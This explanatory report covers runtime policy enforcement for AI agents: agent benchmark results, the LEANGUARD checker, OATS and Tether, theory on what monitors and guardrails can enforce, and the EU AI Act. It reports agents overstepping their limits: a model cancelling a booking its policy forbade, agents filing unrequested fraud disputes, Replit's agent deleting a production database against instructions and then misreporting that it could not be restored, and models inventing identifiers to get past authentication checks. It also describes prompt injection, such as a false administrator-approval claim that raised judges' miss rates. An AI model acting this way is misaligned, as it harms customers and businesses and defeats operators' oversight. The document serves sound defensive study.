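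The top forty models on that leaderboard score within about five points of one another, so the test may no longer separate them well. Some errors also came from the test itself. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults, such as incorrect answer keys, in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. Sierra, the company behind the original test, corrected many of these faults in *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026. *τ³-Bench* reports a score of about 85% for text agents that reason before answering.

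An agent can also pass some tasks by doing nothing. In one such task, the customer asks to cancel a booking that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel, and any agent that leaves the database unchanged passes. OpenRouter describes two runs of this task with GPT-4o-mini. The model correctly refused in one run, but cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund in the other.

Agents still do much worse when they have to find the rules first. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* adds a bank with 698 documents. A typical task requires nine or ten tool calls and information from about 19 of the documents. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks on one attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. Many models carried out the expected actions correctly but then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer had only asked for a new card. Qwen3.8 Max has since scored 51.3%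 on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, replaced the banking test in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, which covers 657 business workflows. An agent that breaks any guardrail in a workflow scores zero for that workflow. GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without a violation in 41.6% of the workflows, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%.

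### How LEANGUARD decides on a tool call

At these rates, a company that handles thousands of requests cannot rely on the model alone to follow its rules. *LEANGUARD*, from November 2026, puts a policy checker between the model and its tools. The checker's rules are programs in Lean 4, a language also used to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

The model proposes an ordinary tool call, and LEANGUARD intercepts it before it reaches the tool. LEANGUARD then checks the company's database and a log of earlier actions for the facts that the rules need, such as who owns an order and whether it has arrived. Text in the conversation or in a tool's output does not count as evidence, so a note planted in a product record saying that the customer has approved an exchange has no effect on the decision.

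The compiled rules then decide. A permit places an action in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition that must hold, and a forbid blocks an action outright. LEANGUARD allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule has an error).

The last condition covers missing data. Suppose a rule forbids refunds more than 30 days after delivery, and the delivery date is missing. A poorly written program might evaluate "more than 30 days" as false and allow the refund. LEANGUARD treats the missing date as an error and refuses the refund.

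Rules can also refer to the past. One operator requires an earlier event, such as the agent reading an order before changing it. Another concerns only the previous relevant event, and a third requires that a condition has held continuously since some event. A developer can restrict each operator to a time window or to events about the same order.

The researchers wrote a separate definition of what such rules mean in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. They proved that for every possible history, the checker's answer agrees with that definition. Lean checks the proof when the developer builds the policy, so individual tool calls do not need one. As a result, the agent cannot carry out a tool call that the coded rules forbid, provided that the records are accurate and every call that matters passes through the checker. (The next section covers which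 rules a check of this kind can enforce.)

After refusing a call, LEANGUARD returns the rule that failed and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, so the model can try to correct the call. A second method, proof-guided repair, works without the model. Software tries up to 32 small changes to the call and returns the first version it can prove the rules allow. If an account has spent $60 of a $100 budget and the agent requests another $70, the repair could lower the request to $40, as long as the task allows a smaller amount. The researchers have tested repair only on recorded refusals, so no agent has yet received a repaired call.

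### What the checks prevented and what they cost

*LEANGUARD* tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. It encoded the policies for these three businesses as 45 rules in 583 lines of code. The table compares LEANGUARD with ToolSafe, which assesses each tool call and gives the agent feedback, with Progent, which sets symbolic limits on tool calls, and with no check at all. Each row covers 1,390 runs, and all figures are percentages.

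| Check | Runs in which a forbidden call took effect | Runs a judge model flagged | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 9.7 | 72.7 |
| ToolSafe | 1.6 | Not reported | 71.6 |
| Progent | 2.6 | Not reported | 66.9 |
| LEANGUARD, refusal only | 0.0 | 5.6 | 68.9 |
| LEANGUARD with feedback | 0.0 | 6.5 | 70.9 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because LEANGUARD's own rules define what counts as forbidden in that column. They confirm that the software worked as intended, but this definition biases the comparison with the other two systems in LEANGUARD's favour. The column also undercounts the other systems' violations because the researchers could not check the customer's consent after the fact.

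The judge model assessed the runs against the full written policy, including parts that the researchers had not turned into code. By that measure, LEANGUARD removed roughly a third to two fifths of the violations. The judge was Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models under test, and it made mistakes. For example, it marked 18 permitted activations of mobile roaming as violations because it did not account for records showing that the phone was abroad.

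With feedback, the share of tasks passed fell by 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The rate fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail but rose by more than 2 points in both airline and telecom. The retail loss is probably real, because when the researchers ran one model four times on the official test tasks, its retail score also fell, from 86.9% to 75.0%. One possible cause is that the researchers had made the limit on how often an agent may modify an order stricter than the written policy. That limit was among the reasons for 158 refusals.

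Feedback helped, but most refusals still did not lead to a corrected action. Agents met the missing requirement and completed the action after 5.5% of refusals without feedback and 9.1% of refusals with it. Many of the other actions had no valid correction, because the policy did not allow them or the agent had already done them.

Repair applies to even fewer cases. Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were caused by a wrong value in the call, and the software found a provably allowed change for 88 of these, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the changes sent a refund to the customer's original payment method instead of a different one. In 22 cases the agent later made the same correction by itself, and it passed 16 of those tasks, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were sensible, but agents that found the correction may have been doing better in general.

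### Rule languages and classes of action

Other systems use different kinds of rules. According to *LEANGUARD*, AgentSpec is a domain-specific language (a small programming language for one purpose). Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, conditions to test and an action to take if they hold. For the refund limit of the shop in the first section, the trigger would be a refund request, the condition would be an amount above $100, and the action would be to ask an employee. LEANGUARD adds a proof that its checker follows the formal meaning of the rules. The proof protects against a bug in the checker, but not against a rule that sets the wrong limit.

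*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes the Open Agent Trust System (OATS), which starts from the type of action instead of the facts of one order. Taneja and Weber designed it for agents that run commands on a computer. Both work for Pheo, the company that makes OATS. The system uses fixed patterns to place each command in one of 33 classes, such as changing a password or deploying software. If a command fits several classes, OATS chooses the most severe, and if it fits none, OATS treats it as a general command. It then decides whether the agent can act without approval, based on the agent's record in that class.

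No model takes part in the decision. Taneja and Weber explain that an attacker could write text to persuade a model, and that an auditor can repeat a fixed calculation later and get the same answer. The check takes about 68 milliseconds, most of it spent starting the program. In one test, an agent followed 53 published sets of instructions, each including an action that OATS never allows without approval. The agent attempted such an action in 23 cases, and OATS stopped all 23.

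LEANGUARD's rules also run without a model, but a model can still affect the evidence those rules check. In the τ²-bench tests, a model stood in for the screen on which a customer confirms a change, and some of its errors produced false confirmations. A real shop can avoid this by recording the customer's click on a button.

A system like OATS could control whether a shop's agent can issue refunds without an employee, but it could not determine whether a particular customer is due a refund, because that depends on the order's records.

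### One refund under four rules

Suppose the shop allows a refund only if four conditions hold:

- The request comes within 30 days of delivery.
- The amount is no more than the part of the price that the shop has not yet refunded.
- The customer has confirmed this refund.
- The agent has not already attempted it.

A customer buys a lamp for $90, and the shop refunds $30 because the shade is missing. The customer later asks to return the lamp and confirms a refund of $90. The agent requests that amount, but the checker blocks the request because only $60 is left to refund.

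The agent explains this, and the customer confirms $60. The earlier confirmation was for a different amount, so it doesn't count. The second request passes all four rules. Before sending it to the payment company, the checker records the attempt. The payment company doesn't answer in time, and the agent tries again.

| Rule | Trusted record | $90 | $60 | $60 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | Carrier's delivery date and the server's clock | Pass | Pass | Pass |
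| Within the unrefunded amount | Order total and payment records | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Confirmed by the customer | Click tied to this order and amount, valid once | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Not already attempted | Checker's own log | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The second rule passes on the last attempt because the payment records do not yet show the first $60. Without a log of attempts and a single-use confirmation, the customer could receive the money twice. The agent should tell the customer that the refund is pending, and the shop should ask the payment company what happened before anybody tries again.

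None of the four facts should come from the model. The model may have misread the delivery date, or the customer may have given it the wrong one. It may have no record of the $30 refund if an employee issued it by telephone. It can also mistake "that sounds about right" for consent, and after a timeout it may wrongly report that no refund went through. The model does supply the order number and the amount, and the checker tests both against the records. The checker should also confirm from the login that the order belongs to this customer.

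*LEANGUARD* handles confirmations and repeated attempts in much the same way. It ties each confirmation to the exact action and the current state of the records. It logs each attempt before the tool runs, and the attempt still counts if its outcome is unknown.

### When the code does not match the policy

A checker applies the rule in its code, even if that rule differs from the written policy. Suppose a programmer counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. On 4 December, 24 days after the lamp was delivered but 33 days after it was ordered, the checker refuses a refund that the customer is due. The model may confidently tell the customer that the period has expired. The proof that the checker follows its rules is still valid, because it covers only the coded rule.

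The fourth rule is even easier to get wrong. If the code blocks any second refund on an order, the earlier $30 refund stops the customer from getting the remaining $60. If it instead blocks any refund that matches an earlier one in amount, a customer who returns two $20 items on different days gets a refund for only one.

A mistake in the checker's code also affects every customer in the same position, whereas a model might misapply the rule in one conversation and get it right in the next. The code's mistake can do more harm, but it is easier to find. The shop can run old refund requests through the new rules and compare the results with its employees' decisions. It should test values on either side of each limit too, such as day 30 and day 31, or $60.00 and $60.01. Whoever is responsible for the refund policy should approve the expected answers, since a programmer who misread the policy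 would probably make the same mistake in the tests.

An omitted rule can do as much harm as a wrong one. *LEANGUARD* drafted its rules with a model-based tool, then reviewed and corrected them by hand. The coded policy still left out some requirements that the judge model looked for, including one to collect all the items for an exchange before starting it and a limit on the total mobile data a customer could add. The policy was meant to cover only rules that a check on tool calls could enforce. A company should keep a list of the rules its code leaves out and decide who or what checks them.

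### An instruction and a credential

A policy checker checks only the calls that go through it. For example, a checker on refund requests would not stop an agent with the password for the shop's main database from deleting every order.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which makes tools for writing and running software. He had told the agent not to make changes without permission, but it deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases.

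Instructing an agent not to touch the production database makes it less likely to delete data there. If the agent's credentials give it no access to production, the database rejects any delete command regardless of the model's input or reasoning, so the developer doesn't need to know how often the model follows the instruction.

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. The shop's agent needs to read the current customer's orders and submit refund requests. It doesn't need to edit payment records, see other customers' addresses or delete anything. The policy checker can hold the credential for issuing refunds, so that the agent can't issue a refund without going through the checker.

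A second experiment in *LEANGUARD* let agents read records but not change them, and tested them with ordinary tasks and with attacks that instructed them to do something harmful. (The figures here exclude the medical tasks, where most runs failed because the checks blocked patient registration.) Direct attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% without the restrictions. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 60.2% to 24.3%, because many of them required a change to the records. In telecom, where few ordinary tasks required such changes, success stayed at about 75% while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

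Restricting access was much less effective at preventing harmful statements. In travel and customer service, some attacks only had to get the agent to give a harmful reply, such as a false description of company policy. These attacks succeeded 41.0% of the time without access restrictions and 30.2% with them. Air Canada's chatbot also misstated company policy, although nobody was attacking it.

### Test copies, approvals and backups

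Developers also need a separate test environment where an agent can make mistakes. It has its own credentials and its own database of invented or anonymised records. If an agent deletes that database, the developer loses some time but customers are unaffected. The test and production environments must not share a password, or a command meant for the test copy could reach production. Likewise, a test copy of the shop should connect to a simulated payment service.

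Some actions have to happen in production and are hard to undo, such as deleting an account or paying someone outside the company. A person should approve these before they run. The approval screen should show facts from the company's records, because an employee who sees only the model's summary may approve the model's mistake.

Taneja and Weber argue that people eventually switch off a control that interrupts them at every important action. OATS therefore lets an agent earn permission to act alone in the less severe classes, while 13 of the 33 classes always require approval. Taneja and Weber warn against granting this permission after ten good results. If an agent has the same probability p of making a mistake on each action, independently of the others, its chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 25.9%, so ten successes cannot rule out an error rate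 of one in four at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 299 successes in a row.

Besides its $100 limit on each automatic refund, the shop should cap the daily total, since a faulty agent could issue hundreds of small refunds before anybody noticed.

Backups limit the damage when the other protections fail. Replit's agent told Lemkin that the deleted database could not be restored, but restoring it worked. A company should test whether it can restore its backups before an incident happens, and keep them where the agent's credentials cannot delete them. If the shop backs up its database every midnight and loses it at three in the afternoon, it still loses 15 hours of orders. Restoring a backup also cannot reverse a payment or recall an email, so those actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

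## Limits proved for runtime checks: which rules can be enforced

The refund checker in the previous section blocks every request that its coded rules forbid. No similar software could make an agent answer every customer or guarantee that it never writes anything misleading. Better engineering can reduce some of these failures, but researchers have proved that no runtime check can enforce certain rules. The proofs are about idealised programs, so how far they apply to a real system depends on their assumptions.

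### Monitors that can only halt a program

A monitor watches a program's steps as it runs. The simplest kind can only allow the next step or halt the program. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. Any violation of a safety property happens at a definite step, and nothing the program does afterward can undo it. Formally, if an execution breaks the rule, there is a step i such that every execution with the same first i steps also breaks it.

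"Never email an outside address" is a safety property. The agent breaks the rule at the moment it sends such an email, and no later action can undo the breach. The monitor can halt the agent just before that step. "Eventually answer the customer" is not a safety property, because the agent might still answer no matter how long the customer has waited. The monitor can therefore never establish a violation, and halting the agent would only ensure that no answer came. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce. A monitor can stop a seller who has been paid from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

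Whether a rule is a safety property depends on its wording, not on whether it protects people from harm. The shop's rule about suicide is a safety property if it says "The next reply must contain the crisis line's number", because a reply without the number definitely violates it. It is not a safety property if it says "Pass the conversation to a person at some point", because the handoff could still happen later.

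Adding a deadline means the rule is broken at a definite moment, but a monitor that can only halt the agent still can't enforce the deadline. If the shop promises an answer within 24 hours, the 24 hours keep running after the agent is halted. Schneider points out that a limit counted in the program's own steps is different, because halting the program also stops the count. Such a monitor could therefore enforce a rule that the agent must answer one customer before it opens another customer's case.

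### Monitors that can hold back and rewrite actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also suppress the program's actions and insert new ones. They judge monitors on soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if everything that takes effect obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of behaviour that already obeyed the rule. A monitor that blocks everything may be sound but isn't transparent.

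An edit automaton is a monitor that can both suppress and insert actions. It can make the program's actions appear to have taken effect while holding them back, then release them once they form a valid sequence. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. Suppose an exchange at the shop requires the agent to cancel one item and order another. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either forbid the cancellation or risk the agent stopping halfway. An edit automaton can hold the cancellation until the agent orders the new item, then carry out both.

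Ligatti and colleagues' *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) extends the theory to programs that may run forever and proves that edit automata can enforce a wider class of rules, called renewal properties. An endless execution satisfies such a rule exactly when it keeps reaching points at which everything done so far is valid. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so is the exchange rule if the agent finishes each exchange before starting the next. If the agent always starts a new exchange before finishing the last one, there may never be a point at which no exchange is open. A monitor that has to keep the actions in order could then never release any of them.

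Holding an action back also fails when the agent needs a real response to it. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation comes. A checker that has to decide immediately on an irreversible payment cannot enforce the rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block an agent that would have confirmed.

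A monitor that can insert actions could send the waiting customer a standard reply. That would satisfy the wording of the rule "eventually answer the customer", but it probably wouldn't answer their question.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of holding back actions to agents that run commands on a computer. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, intercepts the command's network requests, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows everything the command did. For example, it can let an agent upload a status report, then refuse the identical command after the agent has copied a confidential file into the report.

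Rules against leaking information are difficult for any monitor to enforce. Whether a report reveals a secret depends partly on what the report would have said if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only what actually happened. Schneider notes that monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule instead. Tether, for instance, treats any script that reads one file and then writes another as having passed information between them, even when it has not. On two benchmarks for coding agents, it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly flagged 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Its scope excludes activity it cannot trace, such as database queries, and attacks whose harm lies only in the meaning of what the agent writes.

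### When a perfect output guardrail can exist

A refund request has a few fields with known meanings, whereas a reply to a customer can be almost any text. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, asked when a program could judge every possible text correctly. They use these definitions:

- A policy is a set of forbidden texts. All other texts are permitted.
- A generator is a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into an output. It is "full" if every finite text is the output for some prompt and seed.
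- A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict, block or pass.
- A perfect guardrail, which the paper calls an exact guard, blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for any text, whether the policy forbids it. According to the main theorem, a full generator can have a perfect guardrail if and only if the policy is decidable. For an undecidable policy, any guard will misjudge infinitely many outputs, so a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

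For one direction of the proof, an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other, suppose we have a perfect guard and want to know whether a text w is forbidden. We can try prompts and seeds one after another until the generator produces w, which must happen eventually because the generator is full. We then give the guard that prompt and w. A perfect guard's verdict is correct, so this procedure decides the policy.

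A similar argument shows that this procedure must make infinitely many mistakes. If it gave the wrong answer for only a finite number of texts, a programmer could list the correct answers for those texts in a table. The procedure and the table together would then decide the policy, which is impossible if the policy is undecidable.

A ban on a finite list of phrases is decidable, because a program can read the text once and check for them. The grammars used in constrained decoding are also decidable. The shop can therefore perfectly enforce a ban on competitors' names, but not its actual rule against commenting on their products.

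Suppose the policy forbids any program that would delete the shop's database when run. For any harmless program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then, if M finishes, deletes the database. The new program is forbidden exactly when M finishes. A perfect guard could therefore determine whether any harmless program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in general.

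The theorem covers all programs, including guards built on language models, so using a better model does not change the result. A better model might still make far fewer mistakes on the texts that people encounter. Adding randomness doesn't remove the limit either, because for an undecidable policy and any randomised guard, there is at least one output that the guard misjudges with a probability of at least one half.

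Checking the action instead of the text can avoid the problem. No guard can always predict from a program's text whether it will delete the database, but a monitor can stop the program when it is about to do so. This works perfectly only if the developer specifies the harmful actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop it. It doesn't help when the violation is delivering a forbidden text, since the monitor would still have to judge the text.

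### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not strictly apply to a model with a limit on output length, because such a model cannot produce every finite text. It has finitely many possible outputs, so a perfect guard exists in principle as a table that lists a verdict for each one. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 8,000 tokens, the table would need about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries. A much shorter program might give the same verdicts, but for an undecidable policy no algorithm can produce the correct guard for every limit.

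The theorem also concerns the number of mistakes, not how often they occur. A finite set of texts accounts for nearly all of any generator's traffic. A guard that passed only the permitted texts in this set would never let a forbidden text through and would rarely block a permitted one. Amer and colleagues prove that such a guard exists for any error rate above zero, but not that anyone can build it. They state that their results do not show that guardrails are ineffective.

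A low average error rate is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the inputs. If a share α of uses come from attackers, each attack gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. For example, if one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $50,000, the expected loss is at least five cents per use, however accurate the guard is on ordinary traffic.

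Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" in such a policy with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker. They also argue that blocking more replies is not necessarily safer, because a blocked reply may contain a warning that somebody needs.

The theorem assumes that the policy is a precise set of texts, but many rules do not define one. "Never mislead a customer" defines such a set only once somebody decides which replies count as misleading, and reasonable people may disagree. In everyday use, this vagueness probably causes more mistakes than undecidability does.

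### Agents with tools and fallible judges

Ray covers agents whose actions may be irreversible and whose guardrails may depend on uncertain judgements. The running example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three rules:

- Total transfers to any recipient must stay within a daily limit.
- The assistant must send nothing after the user revokes its access.
- It must never email personal information to a recipient who is not on an approved list.

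Software can check the first two rules against exact records. Ray proves that a gate (a check that decides before each action) can enforce a safety property without blocking any sequence of actions that obeys it, if the gate's memory can track which sequences are still acceptable. LEANGUARD's refund checks are gates of this kind. The third rule needs a judge to recognise personal information in an email, and the judge will sometimes be wrong.

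Even exact rules can be hard to analyse before use. If a rule language has two counters that can go up and down, no program can always tell whether a set of its rules could ever block anything. Ray shows that a more restricted language avoids this problem. It can express rules such as spending caps, using counters that only go up and are compared only with fixed limits.

When the judge is fallible, the developer has to trade missed violations against wrongful blocks. For each miss rate β, there is a lowest rate of wrongful blocks, roc(β), that any judge can achieve with the information available before the action. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. A real judge may do much worse than this limit, so a better judge or a second one can still help. More information, such as the approved list or the customer's earlier instructions, can lower the limit.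 Misses also add up over a long task, just as small error rates do over many replies.

Ray measured the trade-off by running an agent 949 times under each of three conditions, with attackers trying to redirect it.

| | No gate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | None | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

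The strict gate prevented most of the attacks, but it blocked nearly four in five tool calls and lowered task completion by about 7 points. The lenient gate caused little disruption, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a gate running exact checks before each action could raise an agent's task success. The blocked actions would have silently corrupted the records and left the agent unable to complete the task. This may also explain the small gains that LEANGUARD showed on airline and telecom tasks.

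### Error rates with and without the guardrail

A developer might test a guardrail by recording an agent's actions without it, running a judge over the recording and calculating how many violations the guardrail would catch. Ray proves that this test can be misleading no matter how much data it uses, because blocking an action can change what the agent does next.

The proof compares two agents, A and B, that each propose two actions. The judge gives every action the same score, so it cannot tell violations from acceptable actions. For both agents, the first action is a violation 20% of the time (an illustrative figure). If the first action goes ahead, the second is always acceptable. If a gate blocks the first action, A's second is still always acceptable, but B's is a violation 20% of the time.

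A gate that must prevent every violation has to block the first action of both agents, and that block is wrongful 80% of the time. It can then allow A's second action but has to block B's. On average, it blocks 0.8 acceptable actions per run for A and 1.6 for B. No test on recordings made without a gate could reveal this difference, because those recordings look the same for both agents.

Ray also ran 389 tasks with and without each gate. The strict gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes an agent's later behaviour. Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of them, and a second set of runs without a gate would show how many.

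*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes similar behaviour on τ-bench, the customer-service test in the previous section. Models invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after being blocked. The survey also finds that current runtime monitors guarantee the safety of only the next step or a short series of steps, not of a whole task. A developer should therefore test the agent with the guardrail on, and let the agent respond to each block.

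### What the statistical guarantee assumes

A developer can choose the judge's threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on missed violations. The method, conformal calibration, starts from a sample of known violations. The judge scores each one, and the developer sets the threshold low enough that few would have passed. To keep the chance of an unsafe run below δ over H actions, Ray limits the miss rate for each violation to δ/H. With n known violations, the threshold is the kth-lowest score, where

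k = ⌊(n + 1)δ/H⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down. If k is zero, the gate has to block everything.

With a 5% limit, the developer needs at least 19 known violations to avoid blocking everything for a single action, and at least 399 for runs of 20 actions. Ray also gives a version that calibrates on whole runs and avoids dividing by H, but it requires a sample of runs that represents future ones.

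Ray tested the method on 23 judges with 35 examples of violations, using about half for calibration at a time. At a 5% limit on missed violations, every gate blocked everything. At a 10% limit, the gate based on Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable requests. The guarantee does not limit wrongful blocks.

The guarantee also relies on exchangeability: the known violations and those that occur in use must be like draws from the same source in random order. A change in customers or in the agent can break this assumption. Even when it holds, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses more violations than the guaranteed average.

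Attackers can break the assumption. Ray added a 16-token false claim of administrator approval to the text the judges read. At a fixed threshold, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The developer can compensate with a stricter threshold only if they have established the largest increase an attacker could cause and that increase is smaller than δ/H, which is 0.25% for a 5% limit and 20 actions.

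### Choosing where to enforce each rule

Some rules suit a runtime check, and others need a different kind of control. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a scheme for deciding between the system's design, a runtime check, escalation to a person and a later audit. The case for a runtime check is strongest when the answers to these six questions are yes:

- Must the control act before the harm occurs?
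- Can software observe the relevant facts in advance?
- Can somebody write the rule precisely?
- Does applying it require little social or ethical judgement?
- Is the action hard to undo?
- Will the log clearly show what the control did?

Koch also asks developers to specify who is acting, the action, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence to keep and who is responsible. In one example, an agent buys supplies for a company. A runtime check suits the rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval, and it can record the approval and the time. It does not suit the rule that the agent must rank suppliers fairly, so Koch assigns that rule to design, audits and human review of exceptions.

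Consider a bank whose assistant answers questions and transfers money. Koch's criteria could sort five of its rules as follows.

| Requirement | Main control | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| No access to other customers' accounts | Design | The assistant's credentials cover only the logged-in customer |
| No transfers above the daily limit | Runtime check | A policy checker adds up the day's transfers from the bank's records |
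| An answer to every complaint within five days | Human escalation | A timer passes unanswered complaints to an employee on day four |
| No misleading financial advice | Human escalation, with other controls | An adviser handles requests for personal advice |
| Equally good service for customers of all ages | Later audit | Reviewers compare samples of conversations across age groups |

The complaints rule needs a person because blocking an action cannot produce an answer. The rule on equal service needs an audit because no single conversation can show whether older customers generally get worse answers.

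The criteria conflict for misleading financial advice. A customer may act on a bad reply immediately and lose money, which is a reason to check the reply before it goes out. But even a true statement, such as "this fund gained 12% last year", can mislead by leaving out the risks. Whether it does may depend on the customer's savings and plans, which the bank may not know. Koch's default is to send ambiguous decisions with serious consequences to a person, but an adviser can't read every reply.

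The bank could divide the rule into parts. The assistant would answer product questions only from approved texts, and an exact filter would block phrases such as "guaranteed return". A classifier would look for replies that recommend a product and send them to an adviser. It would have a stated target for recall and a limit on false positives. Advisers would also read a random sample of the replies that passed these checks, to estimate how many misleading ones got through.

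The scheme gives no weights to its criteria, and Koch has not tested it on real deployments, so two teams could reasonably divide the same rule differently. Koch also warns that turning a broad requirement into a specific control can change the requirement's meaning. A month without banned phrases in the filter's results would be weak evidence that the assistant had misled nobody. The advisers' sample would be much better evidence, because it tests the original rule.

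## The EU AI Act: sorting applications by use

Koch's criteria help a developer choose a control for each rule, but they do not determine how much control an application needs. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), that depends mainly on what the application is for. Using a language model to draft advertisements can create almost no legal duties, while using the same model to rank job applicants can create many.

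The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and releases it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A system's risk category depends on its intended purpose, defined as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), evidence of this purpose includes the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider has to determine the category before releasing the system.

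Besides sorting applications by use, the Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The resulting duties fall on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever their customers build.

### Prohibited, high-risk and transparency categories

The Act bans some uses outright. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

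The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added the newest ban, on non-consensual sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse material. A provider may not release a system whose purpose is to generate such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks adequate safeguards. The legality of a general image generator can therefore depend on its guardrails. The Omnibus lists refusal training, runtime prompt guardrails and content filters as examples of safeguards. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, but they do not have to be perfect. A provider would therefore need test results, including results from attempts to get around the safeguards.

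High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. A system can fall into this category in two ways. The first is through product safety law, if the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. Software that helps control a surgical robot is an example. The Omnibus excludes features that only provide convenience or assistance, unless their failure would endanger someone.

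The other way is through Annex III, a list of specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An application must match a listed use, not just fall within one of these areas. For example, an assistant that tells new employees about company policies is used in employment, but it is not on the list if it has no effect on hiring, evaluation or working conditions.

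Transparency duties apply to some systems in any permitted category. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* covers the duties for chatbots, synthetic content and emotion recognition. Under Article 50, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious, and providers must mark generated content so that software can detect it.

### The exemption for minor tasks

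A system used for a purpose on the Annex III list can avoid the high-risk category if its task fits one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files.
- It improves finished human work without changing the result, for example by making the wording clearer.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grading, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
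- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

The European Commission interprets these exemptions narrowly. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but not if it labels them as "useful" or "less useful". An assistant does preparatory work when it finds the relevant law for a benefits officer, but not when it recommends a decision on the case.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate characteristics such as a person's reliability, performance or likely behaviour. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses a system to check whether past hiring decisions followed its policies. The system might be exempt, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A language model that scores individuals will rarely qualify, because scoring a person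 usually involves profiling.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document their reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the document and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties. Dividing the work among several models or agents does not avoid those duties, because the Commission would assess them as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

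Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### What high-risk systems must have

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the main duties as risk management, quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy, and conformity assessment (a check before release that the system meets the requirements).

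Risk management under Article 9 continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduces them. The provider also tests the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Testing only the first replies of an assistant that holds fifty-turn conversations would be hard to defend, because compliance can fall far as a conversation goes on.

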